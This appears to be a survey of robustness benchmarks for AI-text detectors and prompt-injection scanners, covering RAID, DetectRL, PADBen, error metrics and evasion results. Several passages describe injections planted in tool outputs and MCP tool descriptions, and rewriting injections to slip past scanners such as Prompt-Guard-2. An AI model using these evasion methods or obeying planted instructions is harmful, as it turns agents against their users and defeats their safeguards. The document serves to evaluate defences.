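# Benchmarks for measuring how well detectors withstand adversarial rewriting

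## What detectors do and how their errors are counted

A detector is a program that scores a text and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors flag writing that a language model produced, and people use them to check student essays, moderate websites and screen job applications. Others, known as injection scanners, look for prompt injections. These are instructions that someone has planted in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the description of a software tool, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

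Adversarial rewriting means changing a text's wording or characters to avoid detection while keeping its meaning or function. A robustness benchmark measures how well detectors still work on texts changed this way. It consists of target texts (which a detector should flag), innocent texts (which it should not), a set of alterations, and a rule for counting errors.

### Scores and thresholds

The score is a single number, and a higher one usually means a more suspicious text. In *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of machine-written text, a detector flags a text if its score *s* is at least the threshold *δ*.

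The operator picks the threshold, often by running the detector on texts that should not be flagged and checking their scores. *NormDetect* (2026), which deals with machine-written posts on web platforms, sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of a pool of human documents score above it. *PVDetector* (2026) does the same for prompt injections, using 100 harmless queries and a limit of 1%. Many detectors also come with a default threshold of 0.5, which guarantees no particular error rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen injection scanners on harmless outputs from simulated agent tasks. At the default threshold, individual scanners flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of the outputs. One scanner, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had changed.

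### Kinds of detector

Trained classifiers are the most familiar kind of detector. Developers show an existing language model, such as RoBERTa, many texts labelled human or machine and adjust it until its output separates the two groups. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that these classifiers do exceptionally well when the test texts closely match the training texts, which no deployed detector can count on.

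A different approach needs no labelled examples. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the text it produces tends to be made of tokens it rated as probable. So a detector can run a language model over a suspect text and measure how predictable the text is. Binoculars, one of the best-known detectors of this type, computes a ratio:

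$$B(x)=\frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(x)}{\log \mathrm{XPPL}(x)}$$

The numerator (log-perplexity) measures how improbable the words of text *x* are under one model. The denominator (log-cross-perplexity) measures how improbable a second model's predictions at each point are under the first model. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so dividing one by the other removes some of its effect. Machine text has a low ratio, so *NormDetect* uses 1 − *B*(*x*) to make a high score mean "machine". DetectGPT, an earlier detector, changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability drops, since the drop is usually larger for machine text than for human text.

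Watermark detectors depend on cooperation from the company whose model wrote the text, because they test for a statistical pattern that the model leaves in its output. Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system puts this pattern in "low-stakes" choices between words and uses no hidden characters. *Sem-Detect* (2026), an article on machine-written peer reviews, notes that watermarking requires control over generation, so it is of little use when nobody knows which model wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark can turn up in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the detector is meant to identify text Claude wrote or any text Claude processed.

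Most injection scanners are also small trained classifiers. They screen each tool output before the agent sees it and drop whatever they flag. Some scanners work earlier, screening the descriptions of the tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a server sends the agent a list of tools with a free-text description of each. Agent software copies those descriptions straight into the model's input, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them.

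Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, built a simple scanner that checks a tool's description at registration for instruction-like phrasing, encoded content and unusual length. It rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 innocent descriptions. The attack figure counts scenarios rather than single descriptions; the 45 scenarios contained 95 descriptions, and one flagged description was enough to reject a scenario. Six of the nine innocent descriptions flagged only pointed the model to a neighbouring tool, which is normal in good documentation. More elaborate scanners ask a language model to judge the description, which also produces false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that a Cisco scanner of this type labelled tools unsafe because they had powerful but legitimate capabilities.

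### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector has scored 100 innocent texts and 100 target texts, with the results below. The numbers are invented.

| Score | Innocent texts | Target texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 4 | 25 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.0 to 0.3 | 60 | 5 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags the 15 innocent texts and 85 target texts in the top three rows. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent texts the detector flags, here 15%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of target texts it flags, here 85%. Some papers instead report the false-negative rate, the share of target texts the detector misses, also 15% here.

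If the threshold is raised to 0.9, only one innocent text still scores above it, so the FPR falls to 1%, but the TPR also falls, to 40%. Researchers would write this result as "40% TPR at 1% FPR". Both pairs of numbers correctly describe the same detector at different thresholds.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target text scores above a randomly chosen innocent one. The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. If a pair from the same row counts as half, the target text scores higher in 9,080 of them, for an AUROC of about 0.91. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1.0. A reader who saw only the AUROC would not know that this detector misses 60 of 100 target texts when the operator allows few false alarms.

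Real detectors can be much worse than this one. The detector described in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) caught 98.5% of machine texts at the default threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false positives but reduced the true positive rate to 1.2%.

Attack success rate (ASR) measures the same events from the attacker's side. It is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves a stated goal, so it depends on which goal is stated. Suppose the 100 target texts in the table are prompt injections, and 60 of them get past the scanner at a threshold of 0.9. If the agent then obeys 20 of those 60, the ASR is 60% for evading the scanner and 20% for making the agent act.

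An ASR also means little without the rate at which unaltered machine texts evade detection. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets succeeded 30% of the time at the default threshold and 97% at the strict one. But 98.8% of unaltered machine texts also evaded detection at the strict threshold, so the 97% is hardly evidence of the swaps' effect.

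The choice of which cases to count can also change the attack success rate (ASR). Shaikh and Montaruli ran poisoned tool descriptions against 18 models and divided the attacker's successes by successes plus failures, leaving out runs that crashed, which gave an ASR of 22.9%. Counting every crash as a failure for the attacker would have given 22.4%, and counting every crash as a success 24.9%. Their definition of success matters more. Most of the 2,113 successes were tool calls aimed at the attacker, and Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed that the planted secret arrived in only 255. That number is low partly because many of the test tools returned a canned reply and could not have sent anything.

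### What rewriting changes

*Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) sorts alterations into three levels. Character-level changes include typing errors, look-alike letters and invisible characters. Word-level changes replace, delete or reorder single words, and most often swap in synonyms. Sentence-level changes paraphrase, split or merge whole sentences or passages.

The levels differ in how easily a defender can undo them. Invisible characters change how the detector splits the text into tokens without changing how the page looks to a reader, but a program can strip them out. Shill and Nandi (2026) did this in *Attacking Only Half the Data* and recovered 97% of the documents byte for byte. Synonyms and paraphrases cannot be undone this way because the new text contains no record of the original words.

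Rewriting attacks also differ in which detectors they weaken. Shill and Nandi tested nine machine-text detectors on documents in which synonyms had replaced about a fifth of the words. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%. Binoculars relies on token probabilities, and synonyms are usually less probable than the high-probability words that fill machine text. Trained classifiers respond more to style and general word choice. The AUROC of one such classifier, RADAR, fell by only 0.008, which supports Shill and Nandi's description of trained classifiers as nearly unaffected. At the 1% threshold, however, RADAR's detection rate fell by a third, from 24% to 16%.

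Binoculars and RADAR show why accuracy and robustness need separate measurements. Accuracy is how well a detector does on ordinary text, and robustness is how much of that performance remains on text that someone has altered on purpose. Binoculars is more accurate on ordinary text, but its performance drops far more when words are replaced with synonyms. RADAR's drops less, but it started low, and Binoculars still catches more machine-generated text after the attack. A benchmark that reported only the size of the drop would rank RADAR higher, which is the wrong order for most purposes.

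Watermark detectors also miss more text after it has been altered. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target, but 17% after a quarter of the words change.

A robustness figure also depends on which alterations were tested. A detector that withstands a fixed list of alterations may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed or revised with knowledge of the detector, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

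### Essays and injections

The invented table applies whether the target texts are essays or injections. In both cases, a program scores each text, the scores of innocent and target texts overlap, and someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Rewriting works by lowering target texts' scores below the threshold. The same measures therefore suit both tasks, and a mistake in measuring one tends to appear in the other.

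A false alarm from a machine-text detector may get an innocent writer accused of cheating, whereas one from a scanner drops a harmless tool output and may leave the agent unable to finish its job. An agent typically reads several outputs per task, so each task gives the scanner several chances to raise a false alarm. In Liu's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, enough to block 59.8% of the tasks.

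The larger difference is that a reworded injection must still make the agent act, whereas a reworded essay need only keep its meaning for a human reader. Wording that seems harmless enough to pass a scanner may also fail to make the agent act. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this on 91 injections, using an automated rewriter that had access only to the scanner's scores and had four attempts per injection. The share of injections that Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 scanner missed rose from 59% to 99%, but the share that worked on the target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. For ProtectAI's scanner, misses rose from 65% to 87%, and 19.8% of the rewritten injections worked.

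Rewriting may not have helped this attacker. If Prompt-Guard-2 missed the working originals about as often as the other originals, roughly 23% of the original injections would have both passed the scanner and worked, compared with 15.4% after rewriting. That is a rough estimate from a small sample, and Biswas expects a stronger rewriter to do better. Still, an evaluation that only checked whether the rewritten injections passed the scanner would have recorded an almost complete failure of the scanner.

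Rewording does not always weaken an attack. *GitInject* (2026), a study of injections against AI coding agents, tried ten paraphrases of each of two attacks in each of two locations. All 20 paraphrases worked in the location where the originals had worked, and all 20 failed in the location where the originals had failed. The test covered one model, with a single run per paraphrase. The results may differ from Biswas's because the *GitInject* paraphrases only had to vary the wording, whereas Biswas kept the versions that a scanner rated least suspicious. Changing the words of an instruction seems to weaken an attack less than disguising the fact that it is an instruction.

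Invisible characters inserted into machine-written text cut the detection rate of one trained classifier in Shill and Nandi's study to zero, and the text still read normally. Shaikh and Montaruli's description scanner missed injections written entirely in invisible characters, but the agents did not act on them in any of 209 runs.

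## Fixed attack suites for machine-text detectors

The simplest way to test detectors against rewriting is to alter a collection of texts in advance and run every detector on it. The alterations form a static attack set, which its makers choose before seeing the detector under test and do not revise afterwards. Because all detectors run on the same texts, their results are easy to compare, and testing a new detector only requires running it. When Dugan and colleagues released RAID in 2024, it was the largest collection of this kind for machine-written text.

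### The construction of RAID

Dugan and colleagues began the collection by sampling human-written documents from eight domains, or kinds of writing: scientific abstracts, plot summaries of books, BBC news articles, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and introductions to Wikipedia articles. They collected roughly 2,000 documents from each domain except film reviews, where they got only 1,143, for a total of 14,971.

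They then had language models write counterparts to each document. The prompt included the kind of text and the human document's title, but none of its wording. They didn't specify a length or style because they wanted the output an ordinary user would get. The eleven generators (the models that wrote the test texts) ranged from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The others were GPT-3, ChatGPT, Llama 2, and the plain and chat versions of one model each from Cohere, Mistral and MosaicML.

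Each generator wrote several versions of each text under different decoding settings, which determine how a model picks the next token from its list of probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while random sampling draws one according to the probabilities. Either rule can be used with or without a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again, so there are four settings. The six generators with downloadable weights wrote four versions of each text, and the five that ran on their owners' servers wrote two because they did not offer the penalty. Each human document therefore has 34 machine counterparts, for a total of 509,014 machine texts.

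The last step was to alter every text, including the human-written ones, in eleven ways. Counting the originals, the collection grew twelvefold to 6,287,820 texts.

| Alteration | What changes | Share of possible changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative spelling | American spellings become British | 100% |
| Article deletion | "a", "an" and "the" disappear | 50% |
| Look-alike characters | Letters give way to near-identical ones from other alphabets | 100% |
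| Paragraph breaks | Extra breaks appear between sentences | 50% |
| Number swap | Digits change at random | 50% |
| Paraphrase | A paraphrasing model rewords the whole text | 100% |
| Misspelling | Common spelling mistakes appear | 20% |
| Synonym swap | Words give way to others of similar meaning | 50% |
| Case swap | First letters switch between capital and small | 5% |
| Extra spaces | Additional spaces appear between words | 20% |
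| Zero-width spaces | Invisible characters appear between the visible ones | 100% |

Dugan and colleagues chose these shares by reading the altered texts. They made only a few changes where a reader would soon notice them, as with switched capitals.

They also stated what their attacker can do, which many evaluations leave out. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and has exactly one query, which means altering a text without seeing any score and submitting it once. This rules out attacks that use a detector's inner workings, and also the much easier tactic of revising a text repeatedly based on its score. It also allows the same files to be used to test every detector.

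The RAID team withheld the labels for a tenth of the collection to keep developers from training on the test data. This test set contains 672,000 texts, made up of 200 human documents from each domain and every text derived from them. A developer runs a detector on the unlabelled texts and submits the scores, and the maintainers compute the results for a public leaderboard. The leaderboard lists detectors trained on the other nine-tenths of RAID separately from those that were not.

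### The results of 2024

Dugan and colleagues tested twelve existing detectors on RAID without training any of them on it. They set each detector's threshold separately for each domain so that it flagged 5% of the human texts. The table gives the percentage of machine texts that each of seven detectors caught. These detectors all date from early 2024 or before, so the figures reflect detection at that time.

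| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrase | Synonym swap | Look-alike characters | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 80.3 | 43.5 | 37.7 | 99.1 |
| Winston | 71.0 | 52.6 | 63.6 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 82.2 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GLTR | 62.6 | 47.2 | 31.2 | 24.3 | 97.2 |
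| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 56.7 | 72.9 | 79.4 | 21.3 | 99.9 |

Originality, Winston and GPTZero are commercial products. GLTR, like Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is. The detector in the last row is a classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output.

A detector that withstood one alteration could fail badly on another. Binoculars caught slightly more machine texts after paraphrasing than before, but its detection rate fell 36 points after synonym swaps. Originality's rate rose almost 12 points with paraphrasing and fell 76 with look-alike characters. GPTZero lost only 0.3 points to look-alike characters, but its detection rate on unaltered text was well below those of the other two.

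These rises are odd, because an attack is supposed to make text harder to detect. Dugan and colleagues attribute them to training data, using the RoBERTa classifier as their example. The paraphrasing model builds on T5, and the synonyms came from BERT. Both language models date from the same few years as GPT-2 and RoBERTa and were trained on similar text, so the alterations may have pushed the test texts closer to the classifier's training data. Originality's rise might have the same cause, but outsiders cannot inspect the product to check. This explanation does not apply to Binoculars, which has no labelled training data. Its rise of 0.7 points is not very surprising, though, because the paraphraser is itself a language model, and there is no strong reason to expect its rewording of another model's text to be less predictable than the original.

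Scores in the zero-width column warrant more caution. When these invisible characters were inserted, detectors tended to give every text the same label, and Dugan and colleagues left the reason to future work. A detector that flags any text full of invisible characters, including human-written text, will score 99% in this column.

They conclude from the uneven pattern that it is hard to attack a detector without knowing anything about it. That seems right for their attacker, who might choose paraphrasing and so make Originality better at detecting the text. It is little reassurance against an attacker who knows which detector is in use and can choose the attack that works best against it.

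Some of the largest drops in detection in RAID came from changes in generation settings, without any attack. Binoculars caught 99.9% of the texts that GPT-2 and the non-chat Mistral and MosaicML models generated with greedy decoding, 72.4% of those generated with random sampling, and 0.6% of those generated with sampling and a repetition penalty. Its 79.6% on unaltered text therefore averages texts it nearly always catches with texts it nearly always misses, and an attack can lower the rate only among the texts it would otherwise catch. A suite with different generators or settings would have given a different baseline and a different drop under attack.

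Dugan and colleagues wrote that public robustness benchmarks, including their own RAID, are inherently limited because developers who want better scores will specialise in the particular alterations they contain. They expected this overfitting even among developers who never trained on RAID's texts, and thought it would bring back the inflated accuracy claims that RAID was meant to correct. They hoped that the hidden test set and regular new releases would slow the overfitting.

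### The 2025 shared task

Within a year, nine teams had a chance to tailor their detectors to RAID openly. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, a research competition in which organisers set a problem and publish everyone's results. Entrants received the labelled part of RAID, the names of all generators and domains, links to the sources of the human texts, and the code that performs the eleven alterations. Only the particular articles in the hidden test set were new to them.

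The organisers chose this deliberately, to test whether one detector could handle a long list of conditions that were all known in advance. Comparable competitions had kept some generators and domains out of the training data to see how detectors cope with unfamiliar ones.

The teams submitted 23 detectors over three months. The best one caught 99.4% of unaltered machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. With the attacks included, the two winners, from the companies Leidos and Pangram, each caught 97.7%. Binoculars, which the organisers ran for comparison, caught 71.3%.

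The Leidos team fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small model compressed from RoBERTa, and their winning version sorted texts into several classes instead of just human and machine. Pangram started with a detector it had already trained on many other datasets, found the machine texts in RAID that this detector got most wrong, and retrained it on those texts and their human counterparts. Pangram also normalised every text before detection by replacing unusual characters with standard ones.

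Three alterations were harder to detect than the rest. Averaged over all entries, detectors caught 49.2% of machine texts with look-alike characters, 60.6% of those that were paraphrased and 61.3% of those with synonym swaps, compared with between 64% and 68% for the other eight alterations. Dugan and colleagues point out that preprocessing cannot undo paraphrases and synonym swaps, so a detector has to learn what is in effect a new kind of text.

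These averages include the organisers' four comparison detectors and some very weak entries, one of which caught 6.5% of altered texts. They describe the field more than the difficulty of the problem. The winners' own figures are more informative:

| | Paraphrase | Synonym swap | Look-alike characters | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos (winning version) | 92.3 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 92.7 |
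| Pangram | 91.6 | 96.2 | 91.9 | 99.3 |
| Average of all entries | 60.6 | 61.3 | 49.2 | 67.9 |

Synonym swaps hardly affected Leidos's detector anymore, but they cut Binoculars to 43.5% and two entries from the MOSAIC team, which combined several language models without training on RAID, to 28.5% and 22.7%. The winners still did worst on paraphrased text, but they caught more than 90% of it.

The meaning of the 97.7% result is open to dispute. Dugan and colleagues suggest that a detector that works well on a known set of models and kinds of writing may be what customers need, because most machine text that commercial detectors process comes from a handful of popular models and a few kinds of writing. They add that nobody knows whether the result would hold for more varied prompts, or for text rewritten by paraphrasing services that promise to make it sound human.

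Leakage may also have inflated the results. The human documents in the test set come from public datasets that the organisers had suggested to entrants for extra training data. A detector that had memorised those documents would give them very low scores. The threshold for a 5% false-positive rate would then fall, and the detector would catch more machine texts without being any better at recognising them. The organisers think this unlikely, because the test documents are a tiny fraction of those datasets, and they never released the machine texts.

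Giveaway formatting is another possible explanation for the 26-point gap between Binoculars and the winners. For example, numbered steps appeared only in the machine-written recipes. When the organisers removed the worst cases and retrained a RoBERTa classifier, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. This three-point drop is a real effect, but it explains little of the gap.

The remaining explanation is that the winning detectors had learned the specific conditions of the test. Every generator, domain and alteration in the test was also in the training data, so a high score could reflect either robustness or familiarity with those conditions. The organisers acknowledge that their result implies nothing about unseen models. Measuring robustness to unfamiliar alterations requires training a detector on some alterations and testing it on others.

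### DetectRL: training on one attack, testing on another

*DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,800 human texts from each of four sources: scientific abstracts, news articles, short stories and Yelp reviews. All of them predate ChatGPT, so they are unlikely to have been written with the help of language models. Four models generated the machine texts: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2.

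The alterations are closer to what people do with a chatbot than RAID's are, and they fall into four families. Prompt attacks give the generator instructions to write more human-sounding text. Paraphrase attacks use the same paraphrasing model as RAID, translation into another language and back, and polishing by a language model. Perturbation attacks change characters, words or sentences with standard tools for fooling classifiers. Data mixing combines sentences from several generators, or replaces a quarter of a machine text with human sentences. RAID has no equivalent of the prompt attacks or data mixing.

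Wu and colleagues set detectors four tasks. One measures performance across domains, generators and attacks when the training data resemble the test data. In another, they train a detector on one domain, generator or attack and test it on the rest. In the third they vary the length of the texts, and in the fourth they alter the human-written texts.

These suites report AUROC and F1 but do not fix a false-positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of flagged texts that really are machine-generated, so it is low if either is low. Readers cannot tell from F1 how many human writers a detector would wrongly flag.

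On the first task, detectors that need no labelled examples averaged an AUROC of 77.7% on unaltered machine text, 62.0% after paraphrasing and 39.2% after perturbation. The last figure is worse than guessing, because these detectors usually scored perturbed machine text as more human than human text. Trained classifiers fell only from 99.4% to 97.2% under the same perturbations, but this is weak evidence of robustness because they had trained on similar data, as had the entrants to the RAID competition.

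The second task shows how much of it was preparation. These are the F1 scores of a RoBERTa classifier, by the kind of machine text it trained on:

| Trained on | Tested on prompt attacks | Tested on paraphrase | Tested on perturbation | Tested on mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 95.7 | 94.9 | 64.3 | 89.1 |
| Prompt attacks | 97.2 | 95.0 | 86.2 | 92.9 |
| Paraphrase | 93.7 | 98.3 | 78.8 | 89.4 |
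| Perturbation | 87.0 | 91.5 | 98.7 | 91.4 |
| Mixing | 93.5 | 91.9 | 95.3 | 93.6 |

A classifier trained only on unaltered text scored 64.3 on perturbations, while one trained on perturbations scored 98.7. Training on the attack in advance thus added about 34 points for perturbations, but only about 3 for paraphrase. Training on one alteration also carried over fairly well to others, and the classifier trained on mixed texts did well everywhere. The sceptical reading of the shared task therefore holds far more for some attacks than for others, and the damage from an unfamiliar attack depends on how far it takes the text from anything in the training data.

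Changing the generator could lower a detector's score as much as changing the attack. The classifier scored 99.8 on Claude's texts when it was trained on them, but 62.9 when it was trained on GPT-3.5's. Wu and colleagues suspect the drop comes from differences in how companies build and train their models, but they could not check this.

DetectRL-X, a 2026 successor to DetectRL, covers eight languages and six domains. According to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), it shows that detectors lose accuracy unevenly across writing systems, and that short texts cause more trouble in highly inflected languages than in English. RAID's main collection, DetectRL and PADBen are all in English.

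### The RAID leaderboard in 2026

By 2026, the top detectors on the RAID leaderboard had little room to improve. Mady and colleagues report that a detector named MELD catches 99.8% of machine texts on the hidden test at a 5% false-positive rate, that their own catches 99.0%, and that several commercial products also exceed 99%. The benchmark has hardly changed, as they still describe it as having the eleven generators and eleven attacks it had in 2024, so its newest machine texts are from 2023.

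They also tested whether high scores on RAID carry over to other collections, which is the best evidence so far on the overfitting that RAID's makers predicted. They ran every published detector from the leaderboard on three other test sets. Two come from HC3 Plus, a collection of human and ChatGPT texts. One contains answers to questions, and the other contains summaries, translations and paraphrases. The third, MAGE, contains texts from 27 generators.

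| Detector | RAID hidden test (TPR at 5% FPR) | Average of three other test sets (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | 99.8 | 85.9 |
| DeBERTa-ConPara | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| ADAL | 96.3 | 55.3 |
| TMR | 95.8 | 70.6 |
| Desklib | 91.2 | 79.2 |
| RADAR | 63.9 | 54.3 |

The two columns use different measures. Balanced accuracy averages the share of machine texts a detector flags and the share of human texts it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 50. For the second column, each detector also had to keep one threshold throughout, whereas RAID's procedure sets a new one for each domain. This stricter rule accounts for part of every drop.

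The same rule applied to every detector in the second column, though, so comparisons within it are fair for systems that trained on none of the three sets. ADAL beat Desklib by 5 points on RAID but trailed it by 24 elsewhere, where ADAL did little better than guessing. Anyone choosing between the two from the leaderboard would have picked the detector that was far worse on other text. DeBERTa-ConPara's lead means less, because Mady and colleagues acknowledge training it on other texts from HC3 Plus and MAGE.

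They also tested for overfitting in their own system. A version trained on all of RAID's labelled texts, with about six times as many altered examples, scored 97.1% on the hidden test at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 96.6% for the other version. On MAGE texts from sources that neither version had trained on, it scored 88.6%, compared with 92.0%. The gain is too small to mean anything, since three training runs of a single configuration differed by almost 11 points on the hidden test. The loss is larger than the margin of error from sampling the test texts, but with only one run of each version, chance in the training could still account for some of it.

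In another experiment, they tested a model trained on RAID's texts, including the altered copies, without normalising them. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 85.8% of texts with look-alike characters and 73.8% of those with zero-width spaces. When they normalised each text before scoring it, the model caught 97.0% of both, the same rate as on unaltered text. Normalisation made almost no difference on the other attacks. So for two of the eleven attacks, a RAID score mostly reflects whether the developer cleaned up the characters, which takes very little effort. Across eight versions of the system, the detection rate for paraphrased text ranged from 76% to 90%, and no choice of preprocessing raised it to the rate for unaltered text.

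### PADBen and repeated paraphrase

Paraphrasing is also the weakest part of RAID's attack list, which includes only one paraphrasing model, run once at one setting. A detector may cope with that model better than with others. Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, put 201 machine texts through a commercial service marketed as able to evade detectors. The F1 of Binoculars, whose performance RAID's paraphraser had not reduced, fell from 0.75 to 0.55. In DetectRL, which uses three paraphrasing methods, Binoculars' AUROC fell from 94.9% to 88.3%. The sample of 201 is small and the three studies use different measures, but their results differ enough that any claim that a detector is "robust to paraphrase" should name the paraphraser.

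In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) criticised RAID for paraphrasing each text only once and built a benchmark that includes repeated paraphrasing. They took 16,233 human-written sentences, each with a human paraphrase, from existing collections. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a counterpart to each sentence, and added machine paraphrases of the human originals. They then had a language model paraphrase the machine-written counterparts, once in one version and three times in another.

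This gives five kinds of text, and the benchmark's five tasks each ask a detector to tell two of them apart:

| Task | First kind of text | Second kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human text that a person paraphrased | Human text that a machine paraphrased |
| 2 | Human original | Machine-written text |
| 3 | Human text that a machine paraphrased | Machine text after one paraphrase |
| 4 | Machine text after one paraphrase | Machine text after three |
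| 5 | Human original | Machine text after three paraphrases |

Each task has two formats. In one, detectors score single sentences. In the other, they receive one sentence of each kind and must identify which is which. The results include AUROC and detection rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

Zha and colleagues write in their summary that detectors "fail catastrophically" against repeated paraphrase. Tasks 2 and 5 allow a direct check of this, since they differ only in whether the machine text was paraphrased three times. RADAR, the best of the eleven detectors, had an AUROC of 0.910 on pairs with plain machine text and 0.909 after three paraphrases. This is roughly the result its developers would have wanted, since they trained it against a paraphrasing model that was being trained to evade it. Fast-DetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT, fell from 0.787 to 0.606, while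 Binoculars scored 0.457 both times.

Binoculars did no better than guessing on unaltered text, so the comparison cannot show how much an attack weakens it. Most of the other detectors had the same problem. Seven of the eleven were general-purpose chatbots instructed to act as detectors, and the best of those reached only 0.540 on unaltered text.

The likely cause is length, since a single sentence gives a detector very little to measure. Shportko and Verbitsky found that Binoculars' scores for human and machine text overlap almost entirely at 32 tokens and separate as the text grows, with little further gain beyond 256 to 512 tokens. Wu and colleagues also found that detectors of this type improve steadily on longer texts. Even RADAR, at a 1% false-positive rate, caught only about 6% of single machine-written sentences in PADBen, whether or not they had been paraphrased. The benchmark's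 results therefore reflect the effect of short text more than that of repeated paraphrase, which a version with whole documents would test better.

PADBen adds a distinction between who first wrote a text and who last reworded it. RAID counts every machine paraphrase of a machine text as a target, but its scores do not cover human texts that a machine has reworded. PADBen's third task compares the two, and RADAR's AUROC on pairs drops to 0.748. Zha and colleagues treat this as a failure, which it is if the detector is meant to identify whose ideas a text contains. But a detector meant to recognise machine-produced wording should flag both texts, so failing to tell them apart is not an error.

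## Reporting detection at a fixed false-positive rate

RAID, DetectRL and PADBen report different measures. The choice of measure can change which detector scores best, and sometimes whether an attack seems to have worked.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy, the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly, is the easiest measure to inflate. RAID has 34 machine texts for every human one, so a program that labeled every text machine-written would be 97% accurate. Dugan and colleagues rejected both accuracy and AUROC for the 2025 shared task because of this imbalance, but the imbalance doesn't affect AUROC, which compares one machine text with one human text at a time.

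A high detection rate is easy to get when false positives aren't counted. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran three commercial detectors and an old classifier trained on GPT-2's output on 1,992 human passages and on matching passages from four language models. At a threshold of 0.5, the old classifier caught more than 98% of each model's passages but also flagged 95% of the human ones. Dugan and colleagues (2024) likewise found, when they tested detectors on RAID, that the high accuracies quoted in viral reports were achievable only at similarly high false-positive rates.

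AUROC does take false positives into account, but it gives equal weight to every possible false-positive rate, including rates that no operator would accept. Shill and Nandi measured both AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR on a sample of RAID, before and after the benchmark's paraphrasing model had reworded the machine texts. These are five of their nine detectors:

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, paraphrased | TPR at 1% FPR, unaltered | TPR at 1% FPR, paraphrased |
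|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
| RoBERTa (ChatGPT) | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% |

Paraphrasing raised Binoculars' AUROC, but Binoculars caught fewer machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, while all nine caught fewer machine texts at that rate. The AUROC of Lastde, another detector based on token probabilities, fell by only 0.026, but it caught less than half as many machine texts as before. The two measures also rank detectors differently on unaltered text, where RADAR has a higher AUROC than Binoculars but catches a third as many machine texts.

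Both of Binoculars' results can be true because AUROC is an average over the machine texts, in which each text contributes the share of human texts that score below it. Before paraphrasing, 74% of the machine texts scored above the threshold, and therefore above about 99% of the human texts or more. They contribute roughly 0.74 to the AUROC. The remaining 0.114 must come from the 26% that Binoculars missed, so the average missed text outscored only about 44% of the human texts. The same arithmetic after paraphrasing gives about 80%:

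$$0.74 \times 1.00 + 0.26 \times 0.44 \approx 0.854$$

$$0.68 \times 1.00 + 0.32 \times 0.80 \approx 0.935$$

Before paraphrasing, the machine texts that Binoculars missed were scattered across the range of human scores, ranking on average slightly below the middle. After paraphrasing, they ranked near the top of that range but still below the threshold. AUROC rises because they now score higher than many more human texts, but the operator still catches none of them. Meanwhile, some machine texts that used to score above the threshold have dropped below it.

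Shill and Nandi attribute this to the paraphraser, which they say leaves its own signature on every text and so makes the scores of machine texts more uniform. That fits Binoculars' poor results on some of the originals. Its AUROC was 0.430, worse than guessing, on texts that MosaicML's base model had written with random sampling, so almost any rewording by another model would have raised those texts' scores.

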